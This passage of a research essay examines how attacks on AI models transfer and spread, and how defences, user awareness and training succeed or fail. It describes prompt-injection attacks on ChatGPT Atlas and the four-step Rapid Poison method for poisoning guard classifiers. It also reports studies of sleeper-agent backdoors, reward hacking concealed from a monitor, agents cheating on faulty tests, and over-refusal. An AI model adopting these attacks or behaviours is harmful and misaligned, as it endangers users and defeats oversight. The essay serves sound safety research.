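| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | over 10% on each |
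| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on the more vulnerable models |

Attacks that beat the best-protected model usually worked on the others too, while attacks on weaker models rarely worked on the best-protected ones. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that only attacks that exploit a basic weakness in how models follow instructions can get past strong safety training. A simpler explanation is that only strong attacks beat strong models, and strong attacks tend to work on any model. The test included only 44 attacks on Opus. Participants could also adapt an idea that had worked on one model for use on another, which would make transfer look more common than it is.

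The competition also produced attacks that needed hardly any changes between uses. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own controls, accounted for 63 successful attacks, all by the same participant. These attacks covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models, though not every version necessarily worked on all nine.

An earlier competition, in March and April 2025, showed much the same pattern. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models 1.8 million times and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Attacks on the more robust models again transferred best. Models from the same company also tended to have similar weaknesses, as with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The organisers then tried 4,700 of the best attacks on newer models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the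 competition, also proved vulnerable. The organisers warn that different AI systems could therefore fail at the same time.

Attacks don't always transfer this easily. Mitra's evolved jailbreaks rarely worked on other generations of Gemma. His program kept whatever worked on one model, whereas people in the competitions could look for ideas that would work on several. The share of attacks that transfer also depends on how researchers choose them. Most attempts against Qwen3 VL failed during the 2026 competition, but 53 percent of the attacks in the rerun succeeded against it, because each had already beaten at least one model.

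Newer models can still resist attacks that worked on older ones. In the rerun, 45 percent of the attacks succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. But the improvement in Gemini did not protect Qwen, and an attacker who eventually finds an attack that works on Opus can probably use it on most other models too.

### Sharing a defence

Protection doesn't spread between models by itself, but developers can copy it. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, tested how well this works on 82 models from 24 providers. Their defence put one example of an attack, followed by a refusal, in front of every prompt, without changing the models' weights. For each of 23 models, they tried 220 examples and kept the one that worked best. They then used these examples to defend other models.

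The defence worked better on models that behaved more like the one it came from. Helm and colleagues measured similarity by comparing the models' responses to the same prompts. On average, an example from the most similar model reduced the attack success rate by 32.7 percentage points, compared with 28.6 points for an example from another model by the same company. Three well-chosen source models provided at least 93 percent of the benefit of using all 23. This looks promising for developers who can't build a separate defence for each system.

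However, the advantage of choosing the most similar model fell to less than one percentage point when a language model judged the replies instead of a program that looked for stock refusals. The defence also made the models refuse many harmless requests. On the models for which Helm and colleagues had chosen the examples, the share of harmless requests answered fell from 73 to 41 percent, or from 68 to 47 percent under the language-model judge. On new attacks, harmful answers fell by about as much as harmless ones, so the example had mostly made the models refuse more often whether or not a request was harmful.

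Sharing attacks for training may work better. Chen and colleagues, for example, protected Qwen with injections they had found against Llama. Competitions could supply such data to many developers. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They gave the full set to the British and American government institutes that test AI. So Anthropic received the attacks that beat Opus, but its competitors didn't receive them, even though those attacks worked on most of their models. Wider sharing could help more models, but it would also give more people access to attacks that still work.

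### Identical copies

One update protects every copy of a model that the developer hosts, so the copies don't need to share defences with each other. In the simulated networks, an update that made the shared model fully immune would raise the proportion of protected copies from zero to 100 percent at once.

But identical copies also fail together. Suppose 1,000 companies each face a 1 percent chance per month that someone finds a working attack on their agent. If their agents have unrelated weaknesses, attackers will break about 10 in a typical month and almost never more than 25. If all the companies use the same model, most months will pass without a problem, but about once in eight years an attack will work on all 1,000. The average number of failures is the same, but a bank regulator or a hospital system would find 1,000 failures at once much harder to deal with than 10 a month.

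An attack also spreads more easily between agents that use the same model. Every agent in *Agent Smith* did, so one altered image could work on all of them. Wu, Zhang and colleagues kept this arrangement partly because a more vulnerable system was a harder test of their defence. Mixing several models in a network would lower β for any attack that worked on only some of them.

But mixing models has a drawback when some are much weaker than others. Replacing half of a network's Opus agents with Qwen agents would expose the network to many attacks that Opus resists. It also wouldn't help much against the rare attacks that beat Opus, since most of those work on other models too. Mixing is most useful among models that are about equally robust but have different weaknesses, and the competitions suggest that models from the same company are a poor choice for this.

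### Copies that no update reaches

Even a perfect update protects only the copies that receive it. Health workers could eradicate smallpox partly because the virus infected only humans. Diseases that also live in animals are much harder to eliminate, because they can return from animals after people have stopped passing them on. Attacks can similarly persist in old model versions and downloaded open-weight models.

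OpenAI used GPT-Red to attack its models during training, and credits this with making GPT-5.6 Sol its most robust model against prompt injection at the time. According to The Hacker News (2026), Sol failed about a sixth as often on a test of direct prompt injections as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. People still using GPT-5.5 would not have gained this protection unless OpenAI had also retrained that model.

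Downloaded models, which their developers can't update, often have weaker defences to begin with. In the 2026 competition, the open-weight models were generally among the more vulnerable. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a blog post from the US government's centre for AI testing, also cites an earlier evaluation that found DeepSeek's models easier to hijack than leading American ones.

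A defence can also go unused even when it is already on the user's computer. OpenClaw comes with an isolation setting that completely blocked the attack in *AgentWorm*, but none of the public configurations the researchers examined had turned on the controls needed to stop the attack from spreading.

An unpatched model's effect on people who use other models depends on whether the agents are connected. Attackers can practise on a downloaded model for as long as they like, without a company monitoring them or suspending their accounts. But in the rerun, almost none of the attacks that beat Qwen worked on Claude Opus or Sonnet, which suggests that this practice is poor preparation for attacking the best-protected models. Dziemian and colleagues were confident enough to publish 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed on every closed model they tested. For separate chatbots, then, an unpatched model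 mainly endangers its own users.

In a connected network, unpatched agents can keep an infection going. In the earlier example, R0 is 4 and 75 percent of agents have to be immune. If 30 percent run models that no one can update, only 70 percent can be immune, even with complete protection for all the others. The infection would settle at 5 percent of all agents, or one in six of the unpatched ones. It could be far more common among the unpatched agents if they mostly communicated with each other, as they might if they all ran the same software. They would also keep sending the attack to the patched agents, and if those agents' protection is leaky, some of the messages will eventually succeed.

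## Do the people who use these systems become harder to harm through exposure?

People are carriers of these attacks when they share a jailbreak or try it on another model, and victims when an injected instruction makes their own assistant act against their interests. Victims might develop some protection, because people, unlike deployed models, learn from experience.

To learn from a prompt injection, a user has to notice that something went wrong, identify the cause and be able to act differently next time. Noticing is often the hardest part. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, participants carried out at least one attack on every model that was hidden from the user. If an agent forwards a private email and then writes a normal summary of the inbox, its user learns nothing from the attack and may conclude that the agent works well.

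### The launch of ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI released its Atlas browser on 21 October 2025, about three years after prompt injection became public. OpenAI had already trained the agent to ignore malicious instructions. The model therefore had prior exposure to attacks, but many of its users had probably never let an agent act in their accounts before.

Outsiders had working attacks within days. Futurism's *Barred Out* reports that one researcher got Atlas to print "Trust No AI" instead of summarising a Google Docs document. *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025) describes a web page with buttons that secretly copied a malicious link to the user's clipboard when the agent used them. If the user later pasted the link into the browser, it could open a fake login page and steal their password. A victim would see the damage only after the agent had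 finished, and might well not connect it to what the agent did. Some of the other attacks in Nolan's article had worked on the competing browsers Comet and Fellou, not on Atlas.

OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, described the protections in ChatGPT Atlas the day after its launch (Willison, 2025, *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*). He said OpenAI had systems to detect and block new attacks quickly, and users could run the agent logged out, without access to their accounts. On sensitive sites, a Watch Mode would pause the agent if the user looked at something else. Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection for years, tried Watch Mode on GitHub and an online banking site, and on both the agent kept going after he switched to another application.

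All of these attacks were demonstrations. Neither Nolan nor Willison names anyone who lost data or money, but they were writing in the first two days, and a victim of a well-hidden attack might not have noticed it. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI's Atlas Browser Exposes Users to Security Risks* (2025), an entry in an AI incident monitor, still classifies an Atlas flaw as an incident because someone could exploit it to delete a user's files. A count of such incidents would be a poor measure of how many people attackers have harmed.

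### How often people notice

The most direct evidence on users comes from *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 303 people to do realistic tasks with an agent, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, without telling them the study was about security. Each person did three of nine tasks, and the researchers had compromised the agent in all of them. In one, a hidden note in a CV changed the candidate ranking. In another, a malicious email made the agent send out private information and delete the evidence.

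Afterwards, participants answered a survey about whether anything had seemed unusual, and "unsure" counted as noticing. Even so, only 8.6 percent of those who had seen a general warning at the start counted as noticing, compared with 20 percent of those who had a reminder beside every reply and 25 percent of those who got an alert that interrupted their work when the output was suspicious. Only 2.7 percent of those with the general warning could say what the attack had done.

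The comparison between warnings is less reliable than the overall result. Li and colleagues give two conflicting sets of group sizes, and they also count 85 of the 303 participants as having noticed an attack, presumably because each had three chances. Since every task contained an attack, the study can't show how often people would suspect an agent that was working properly.

Previous bad experiences with AI seemed to help a little. People who had had one, or weren't sure, noticed attacks 9.5 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for those who had not. This is the closest thing in the study to acquired immunity, but the bad experiences were AI failures of any kind, not necessarily attacks. More sceptical people may also be more likely to remember such failures.

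They did trust AI less and said they checked its work more often. But people who said they checked often were no better at noticing attacks than those who said they checked rarely (about 8 percent in both groups). Technical expertise didn't help either. IT professionals noticed slightly less often than other users, and none of them noticed when a coding agent recommended a malicious software package. Li and colleagues think that experts concentrate on the quality of the work and take the process that produced it for granted.

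More than 90 percent of the people who noticed an attack after a reminder or an alert said they would be more careful in future. Li and colleagues conclude that simulated attacks could be an effective form of training, but they did not retest anyone later. People who missed the attacks often trusted the agent more afterwards. One teacher had believed that AI output needed checking two or three times, but decided after the study that it was fine.

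People can miss ordinary mistakes in the same way. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced hidden defects. Participants who missed a defect were often very confident, because they had run general checks that couldn't reveal it.

### What phishing training achieves

Companies have spent years trying to teach employees to resist phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email to get someone to click a link or give away a password. Many send fake phishing emails to their own staff and show a training page to anyone who clicks. These exercises meet all the conditions for learning, since the person who clicks finds out immediately, sees the cause and gets advice for next time.

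Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested this on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. They randomly assigned the employees to five groups and sent each person about one fake phishing email a month for eight months. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a training page, and the kind of page differed by group. It was either fixed text or an interactive exercise, and either general or about the email they had just fallen for.

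Training reduced the average failure rate across the study's ten phishing emails by 1.7 percentage points, with about 13.8 percent of the control group clicking compared with 12 percent of the trained groups. If everyone were equally easy to fool, eight emails would fool about 70 percent of untrained people and 64 percent of trained people at least once, so the training does little against an attacker who keeps trying.

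The choice of email mattered much more. Fewer than 2 percent of people clicked on a request to reset their Outlook password, but 31 percent clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy. By the end, 56 percent of employees had clicked at least once, and hundreds had avoided seven emails before falling for the eighth.

The 1.7-point figure may understate how much training helps the people who receive it, because the trained groups included everyone who had not yet clicked and so had not seen a training page. But most people who did see one paid little attention. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24 percent of them.

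Those who completed an interactive session were 19 percent less likely to fail later than those who left one unfinished. They may have learned from it, or they may already have been more careful. The fixed pages had no such benefit, and people who completed several of them failed more often. This could be because people who failed repeatedly had more chances to complete the training, although the same pattern didn't appear with the interactive version.

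The hospital's compulsory annual security course made no clear difference. People who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as people whose training was more than a year out of date. Ho and colleagues also describe a smaller study in which trained employees did no better than colleagues who had only received emails warning them of the consequences of failing again. Training may therefore help mainly by reminding people that phishing exists.

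### Psychological inoculation

Psychological inoculation borrows the idea of a vaccine more directly. It warns people that someone may try to mislead them, shows them a weakened example and explains what is wrong with it. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments, with 11,759 people, that measured how quickly the effect fades.

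They tested three formats. A text prepared people for a false claim that scientists disagree about the cause of climate change. A game taught players six common tricks by having them spread misinformation in the game. A short video explained how emotional language can manipulate people. The table gives the difference between inoculated and other participants in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

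| Format | Immediately | After 8–9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | No significant effect |
| Video | 0.30 | – | 0.23 |

The text lost about half its effect in eight days. The video's effect seems to have lasted longer in the final experiment, but Maertens and colleagues also report that it was no longer statistically significant within two weeks, so the results are mixed. How much people remembered best predicted how well they resisted misinformation. A second video that repeated the lesson raised the effect after a month to 0.44, while one that only stressed the threat of misinformation made little difference. Maertens and colleagues accept that inoculation protects people less well than a medical vaccine and wears off faster.

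These experiments asked people to judge claims or posts. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested whether people use the lesson without being asked to. Across four experiments, 3,832 people scrolled through an imitation social media feed, watched either a 90-second inoculation video about emotional manipulation or an unrelated video, and then continued scrolling.

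The inoculation video reduced sharing of manipulative posts only when all the posts were artificial and the only trick in the feed was emotional language. The effect disappeared when the feed also included posts with other tricks, or when it was made up of real tweets. The real tweets are a less convincing test, because an emotional tweet isn't necessarily manipulative and people may have had no reason to avoid sharing it. The artificial posts don't have this problem, since both artificial feeds contained the same kind of manipulative post.

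*Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense* (2025) reports a similar failure. People recognised propaganda better while using a tool that pointed it out, but the improvement didn't carry over to a new article they read without it.

People probably find it harder to learn to protect themselves against prompt injection than against phishing or misinformation, because the agent reads the deceptive message and the user sees only the agent's work. Someone reading a phishing email or a false story can at least look for warning signs. Li and colleagues add that people are often suspicious of an unexpected email but tend to trust an assistant they have chosen to use for a task.

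### Asking the user for permission

Developers have agents ask permission before risky actions so that users have a chance to intervene, but people see so many requests that they may stop reading them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of people who work in software, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that the user's review contributed to the problem in 105 of 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, in some cases because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

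A user can notice a problem and react sensibly without being any safer. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the person couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit they had tried to set.

Some coding agents now ask for permission less often. Anthropic introduced an automatic mode in Claude Code, partly to reduce approval fatigue, and other coding agents let users grant permission for a whole session. But according to a review cited in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), current systems often leave users to choose between constant requests and automated decisions they can't inspect. Permission granted in advance may also be wrong for a situation that comes up later.

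### Access and repair

Historians disagree about how much immunity mattered in virgin-soil epidemics, but few doubt that food and nursing saved lives. The harm an attack does to users of AI agents similarly depends on what the agent can access and how quickly someone repairs the damage. Both are easier to change than people's ability to spot an attack.

If everyone who noticed an attack in the study by Li and colleagues could have stopped it, the interrupting alerts would have reduced successful attacks from about 91 in 100 to 75. An agent without access to the user's bank account cannot make a transfer, whether or not anyone notices the attack. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that even a very low failure rate is unacceptable for agents that can use email or banking.

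But an agent without access can't do much of what people want it for. Stuckey recommended the logged-in mode for narrow tasks on trusted sites, such as adding ingredients to a shopping cart, and warned that asking the agent to handle all of one's email is riskier. Willison likes the logged-out mode but objects that this advice leaves security decisions to users, which he considers an unfair burden on almost anyone.

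Stuckey and Willison also disagree about whether users will learn. Stuckey compared prompt injection to the computer viruses of the early 2000s and said that everyone needs to understand how to use agents responsibly. Willison replied that the average person never really learned to avoid viruses, and that phones are safer because their makers tightly restrict what software can do. Neither offers data, but the phishing results fit Willison's view better.

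Quick repair limits how many people an attack can reach. A malicious web page that harms 100 users a day will harm 3,000 in a month, but only 100 if the developer blocks it after one day. Willison sees this as an advantage of a central service like OpenAI's, which can watch for new attacks across all its users, although the repair comes too late for the first victims. Developers can also make individual mistakes easier to undo. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission requests show whether an action is reversible, and that agents ask for extra confirmation when it isn't.

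Users who notice an attack can help others by reporting it, so even a low rate of noticing may be useful. If 100 people fall victim and each has a 2.7 percent chance of working out what happened, there is about a 94 percent chance that at least one of them will. But the people in the study were asked in a survey whether anything had seemed unusual. In everyday use, people may have nothing to prompt them to look back.

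## When does exposure to attacks, or training on them, make things worse?

Some participants in the agent study trusted the agent more afterwards because they hadn't noticed the attack. Exposure can also leave models worse off, and so can defences. One defence, for example, made agents' conversations alike.

### Refusing harmless requests

An immune system can attack the body's own tissue or react to something harmless, such as pollen. The equivalent in a language model is over-refusal, which researchers measure with harmless requests that sound dangerous. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses five collections of these requests and reports the share that the model answers. A program detects refusals by searching for stock refusal words, so it counts an evasive reply without those words as an answer.

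Harmless requests that look like jailbreaks, which may use role-play or a hypothetical setting, are a particular problem. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model refused such requests 17.5 percent of the time. Each request was tried four times, and the model refused 9 percent of them on all four attempts. If refusals had fallen at random, that would have happened to about one request in a thousand. Some harmless requests are therefore almost always refused, while most are usually answered.

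*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to the training data. Harmful requests also contain harmless wording, such as the ordinary database commands "drop" and "execute". A model that learns to refuse the requests may learn to refuse the wording too. The paper proposes picking out this wording and writing harmless training requests that use it. A Llama 2 model refused far more harmless requests when its harmless training data consisted of general instructions instead. This supports the earlier explanation of why over-refusal rose in the past-tense experiment but fell in Sangfor's guard.

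Guard classifiers have become much less prone to refusing harmless requests. Anthropic's first "constitutional classifiers", which learn from examples written to fit a list of rules, refused 0.38 percent of real traffic and increased the compute needed by 23 percent. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a successor that flagged only 0.05 percent, or one exchange in 2,000. A classifier that needs very little compute reads the model's internal activations and passes suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. The system also judges each reply together with the request, which makes coded language easier to spot. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. The new system was both harder to break and less likely to refuse than the old one, so developers don't always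 have to accept more refusals to make a system more secure.

A few users can still be wrongly blocked often when the average rate is low. The original classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the easier chemistry questions in one test and 26 percent of the graduate-level questions in another, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). If one conversation in 1,000 were about advanced chemistry, blocking a quarter of those would raise the overall block rate by only 0.025 percentage points. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes than equally robust smaller ones.

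Anthropic accepted much more over-refusal when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93 percent on a test of graduate-level science, but 56 percent when refusals counted as wrong answers.

In one case, training against an attack increased false alarms. After Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique more than 99 percent of the time. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic says the technique revealed nothing that weaker models couldn't also produce, so the extra false alarms came from guarding against a minor threat.

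Some refusals of legitimate work are deliberate. Anthropic blocks requests for penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system with its owner's permission, until it has better ways to give access only to people it trusts. The policy may be sensible, but a professional whose request is blocked loses as much as one refused by mistake.

Developers can undo some of the damage. Fable 5's classifier initially diverted almost all biology questions to a weaker model. In August, after Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, the number of diverted biology-related requests fell by about 85 percent. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests but gives no figures for how many it misses.

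Shi and colleagues at Google argue that adversarial training need not make a model less useful, although earlier studies had found small but noticeable losses. They report that the hardened Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1392 on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between models' answers, which put it level with other top models. They credit a deliberate effort to preserve the model's usefulness, including training it on responses close to what it would normally write.

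The score shows that a hardened model can perform very well, but there is no score for the same model without hardening, so we can't tell whether hardening reduced its performance. Prompt injection is also an easier case than jailbreaks, because training against it doesn't reward the model for refusing, whereas training against jailbreaks usually does.

### When attackers write the training data

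A system that retrains on observed attacks lets attackers supply part of its training data. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, exploited this in Rapid Response, the method that turns a few observed jailbreaks into many training examples. They note that Anthropic uses the framework in its own safeguards. Their attack works like this:

1. The attacker submits a jailbreak that really works, so the developer's checks accept it as a genuine attack.
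2. The jailbreak also contains a prompt injection, which takes effect only when a language model reads it in order to write variants.
3. That model writes examples of the attacker's choosing, and the system labels them harmful.
4. The guard classifier trains on them along with everything else.

In the experiments, the guard trained on 6,000 examples, half of them harmless conversations. Each submitted jailbreak produced about three examples, so 18 poisoned jailbreaks were enough to control roughly 1 percent of the training data.

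Attackers can use this to cause false alarms. If they plant harmless questions about law, the guard learns to block questions about law, and in one test it blocked 98 percent of them. Across five targeted subjects, it blocked an average of 78 percent of harmless questions, compared with 5 percent of questions on other subjects. Another version blocked at least 95 percent of queries that mentioned ChatGPT. A company could attack a competitor this way, and the developer might not notice because the guard would still work normally on most other requests.

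Causing missed attacks is harder, because the attacker can add only examples that the system labels harmful. Huang and colleagues got around this by choosing a theme, removing it from ordinary requests, and planting those requests as harmful examples. The theme then appeared only in harmless examples, so the guard learned to treat it as a sign of safety. When the theme was Harry Potter, the poisoned guard missed 87 percent of harmful requests that included it, compared with 6 percent for a guard trained on clean data. With another theme, it missed 96 percent. It even missed jailbreaks made with techniques from the same round of training. A developer could therefore test the updated guard on a new jailbreak, see the guard catch it, and release the guard with a flaw known only to the attacker.

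Huang and colleagues tested two remedies. In the first, a language model inspected each submission before the system used it, missing about 10 percent of the poisoned jailbreaks and wrongly flagging 4 percent of the clean ones. At that miss rate, an attacker would need around 175 submissions to get 18 through. In the second, Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, wrote the variants. The false alarm rate on law questions fell from 98 percent to zero.

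The second result offers limited reassurance because the injections came from fixed templates, and Nasr and colleagues had already broken Meta-SecAlign with injections tuned against it. Relying on such a model also means that the defence against jailbreaks is only as good as the defence against prompt injection.

Having people confirm each new threat, as Sangfor does, might not help much, because the submissions are real jailbreaks. Checking the examples the model generates from them seems more promising. In both kinds of poisoning, the planted examples are harmless requests with the wrong label. They would make up about 2 percent of the 3,000 generated examples, so someone who read 100 at random would have a more than 80 percent chance of finding at least one.

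### Training that leaves the trigger in place

A model can also have a hidden weakness before adversarial training begins. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. One model answered normally until it saw a certain marker, then repeated a hostile phrase. The researchers tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that produced the behaviour and penalised it.

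The behaviour survived adversarial training. In some cases, according to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the training taught models to recognise their triggers better. The search had found prompts that set off the behaviour without the real trigger, and penalising the model on those prompts made it misbehave only when the trigger was present. The model therefore looked safer in tests but remained just as dangerous when the trigger appeared.

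Later attempts to repeat the basic result on Llama models had mixed results. Ordinary safety training removed most of the behaviour from one 70-billion-parameter model but not from others. Training the models to talk like pirates suppressed it in most cases, but it returned when the researchers trained them to talk normally again. These attempts did not include adversarial training, so they are evidence of how persistent the behaviour is but not of how often adversarial training makes it worse.

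Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a similar pattern even though nobody had chosen a trigger. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with undisclosed security flaws, which can make a model give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Further training on 10,000 helpful, harmless conversations almost eliminated malicious answers to standard questions. When the prompt asked for an answer formatted like computer code, the model gave malicious answers 0.41 percent of the time, about ten times as often as without that request.

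That is still a low rate, so the corrective training mostly worked. Mixing flawed code and good conversations in one round of training was much less effective. When 20 percent of the mixture was flawed code, the model gave malicious answers less than 0.4 percent of the time on standard questions but 22 percent of the time with the code-like format.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, named after vaccination. During training, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour or explains it, so that the model doesn't learn to behave that way by default. In one test, the training data contained hints that the model was Adolf Hitler. When a question used the format of those examples, the model trained without inoculation gave his name 31 percent of the time. The inoculated model almost never did, but it gave his name nearly every time when the original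 instruction was present. Some inoculated models also gave his name after an instruction that meant the opposite.

Training can also affect what a model reveals about its reasoning. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes earlier work in which a monitor checked a model's reasoning for signs of cheating. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, the model still cheated after heavy training, but its written reasoning no longer showed it.

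A developer who trains a model on an ordinary jailbreak has the actual attack, whereas the adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* never included the real trigger. A jailbreak also usually exploits a gap in the model's refusals, not a rule that someone taught it. In both cases, though, training may cover only what the search for attacks found. Rapid Poison connects the two cases, because a poisoned guard has a trigger, and training it on more jailbreaks that lack the trigger might leave the weakness intact.

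### Reading toxic text

In all of these methods, someone decides how the model should respond to the bad examples. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model instead just learns to predict text, most of it from the web. Developers often remove toxic material from this text beforehand.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether this is wise. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on the same amount of clean web text, plus varying amounts of text from the forum 4chan, which made up 0 to 25 percent of the total. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic. The table shows how toxic the models' replies were on one test, on a scale from 0 to 100.

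| Correction after pretraining | Clean data only | 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Exposure alone made the model worse, but with correction the exposed model ended up less toxic than the clean one. The benefit was largest for steering, which shifts the model's activations away from toxicity as it generates text. Steering worked best with about 10 percent toxic data, and larger amounts helped less.

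Li and colleagues think that a model with more examples of toxicity represents it more distinctly. If each concept i corresponds to a direction v_i of length one in the model's activations, they define its entanglement as

max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

A concept's entanglement is 0 if its direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them or its exact opposite. Steering a model away from a highly entangled concept also disturbs other concepts. In a very small artificial model, a concept's entanglement fell as its share of the training data grew. In the larger models, simple classifiers could detect toxicity slightly more accurately from the activations of the model trained on 4chan data.

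The evidence that this also protects against jailbreaks is weak. Attacks with optimised strings succeeded on 80 percent of requests to the clean model and 82 percent of requests to the exposed one. With strong steering, the rates were 46 percent for the clean model and 38.5 percent for the exposed one, a difference of 15 requests out of 200, which could be chance. Strong steering also damaged the exposed model's general ability to predict text more than the clean model's, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

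Experiments by Dubiński and colleagues suggest the opposite. A model fine-tuned on data containing as little as 5 percent flawed code misbehaved when a prompt resembled that code. But those models learned late in training to produce the flawed code as their own answers, while Li's models were trained on toxic text as part of a general sample of what people write. Neither experiment shows whether training on thousands of published jailbreaks makes a model better at resisting them or more likely to comply.

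### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

A model can also pick up bad behaviour from what it reads during use. Vaid's experiments study cheating by AI agents, with no attacker involved, but they test what happens when agents see a violation and the system approves it.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one wrong test that correct code would always fail. Agents had instructions not to write code just to pass the tests, and to report the problem if they couldn't do the task. Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7 percent of the time when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions and whether each was accepted or rejected.

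| What the agent could see | Share who cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An unmarked cheat and a teammate's warning | 20% |

These figures come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little. Vaid concludes that rejecting a cheat offers little protection. That seems too strong for the AI reviewer, since 34 percent is far below 94 percent, though it is still far above the rate among agents who saw only honest work. In other experiments, most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected.

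Vaid suggests two reasons: an accepted cheat shows agents that the system tolerates cheating, and it shows them how to cheat. The first clearly matters, because 30 of 68 agents cheated with no example to copy when one added sentence said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. The second would explain why rejected cheats still spread, since the record contains code that passes the faulty test.

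In earlier experiments, records of unsafe work and records of an attacker's attempts had opposite effects. Apparent approval may also explain this difference, because only the records of unsafe work presented bad behaviour as normal.

On a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent of agents cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent. Most of the effect therefore disappeared once the conversation was gone, as expected when the weights haven't changed.

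Models also differed greatly. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and can't say which part of its training made the difference.

For systems that use susceptible models, Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and warning the team before the work is accepted. When the record carried no verdict, one honest warning cut the number of cheats from 54 to 18 out of 84. No one has yet tested whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record, so that no other agent reads it, would stop the spread.
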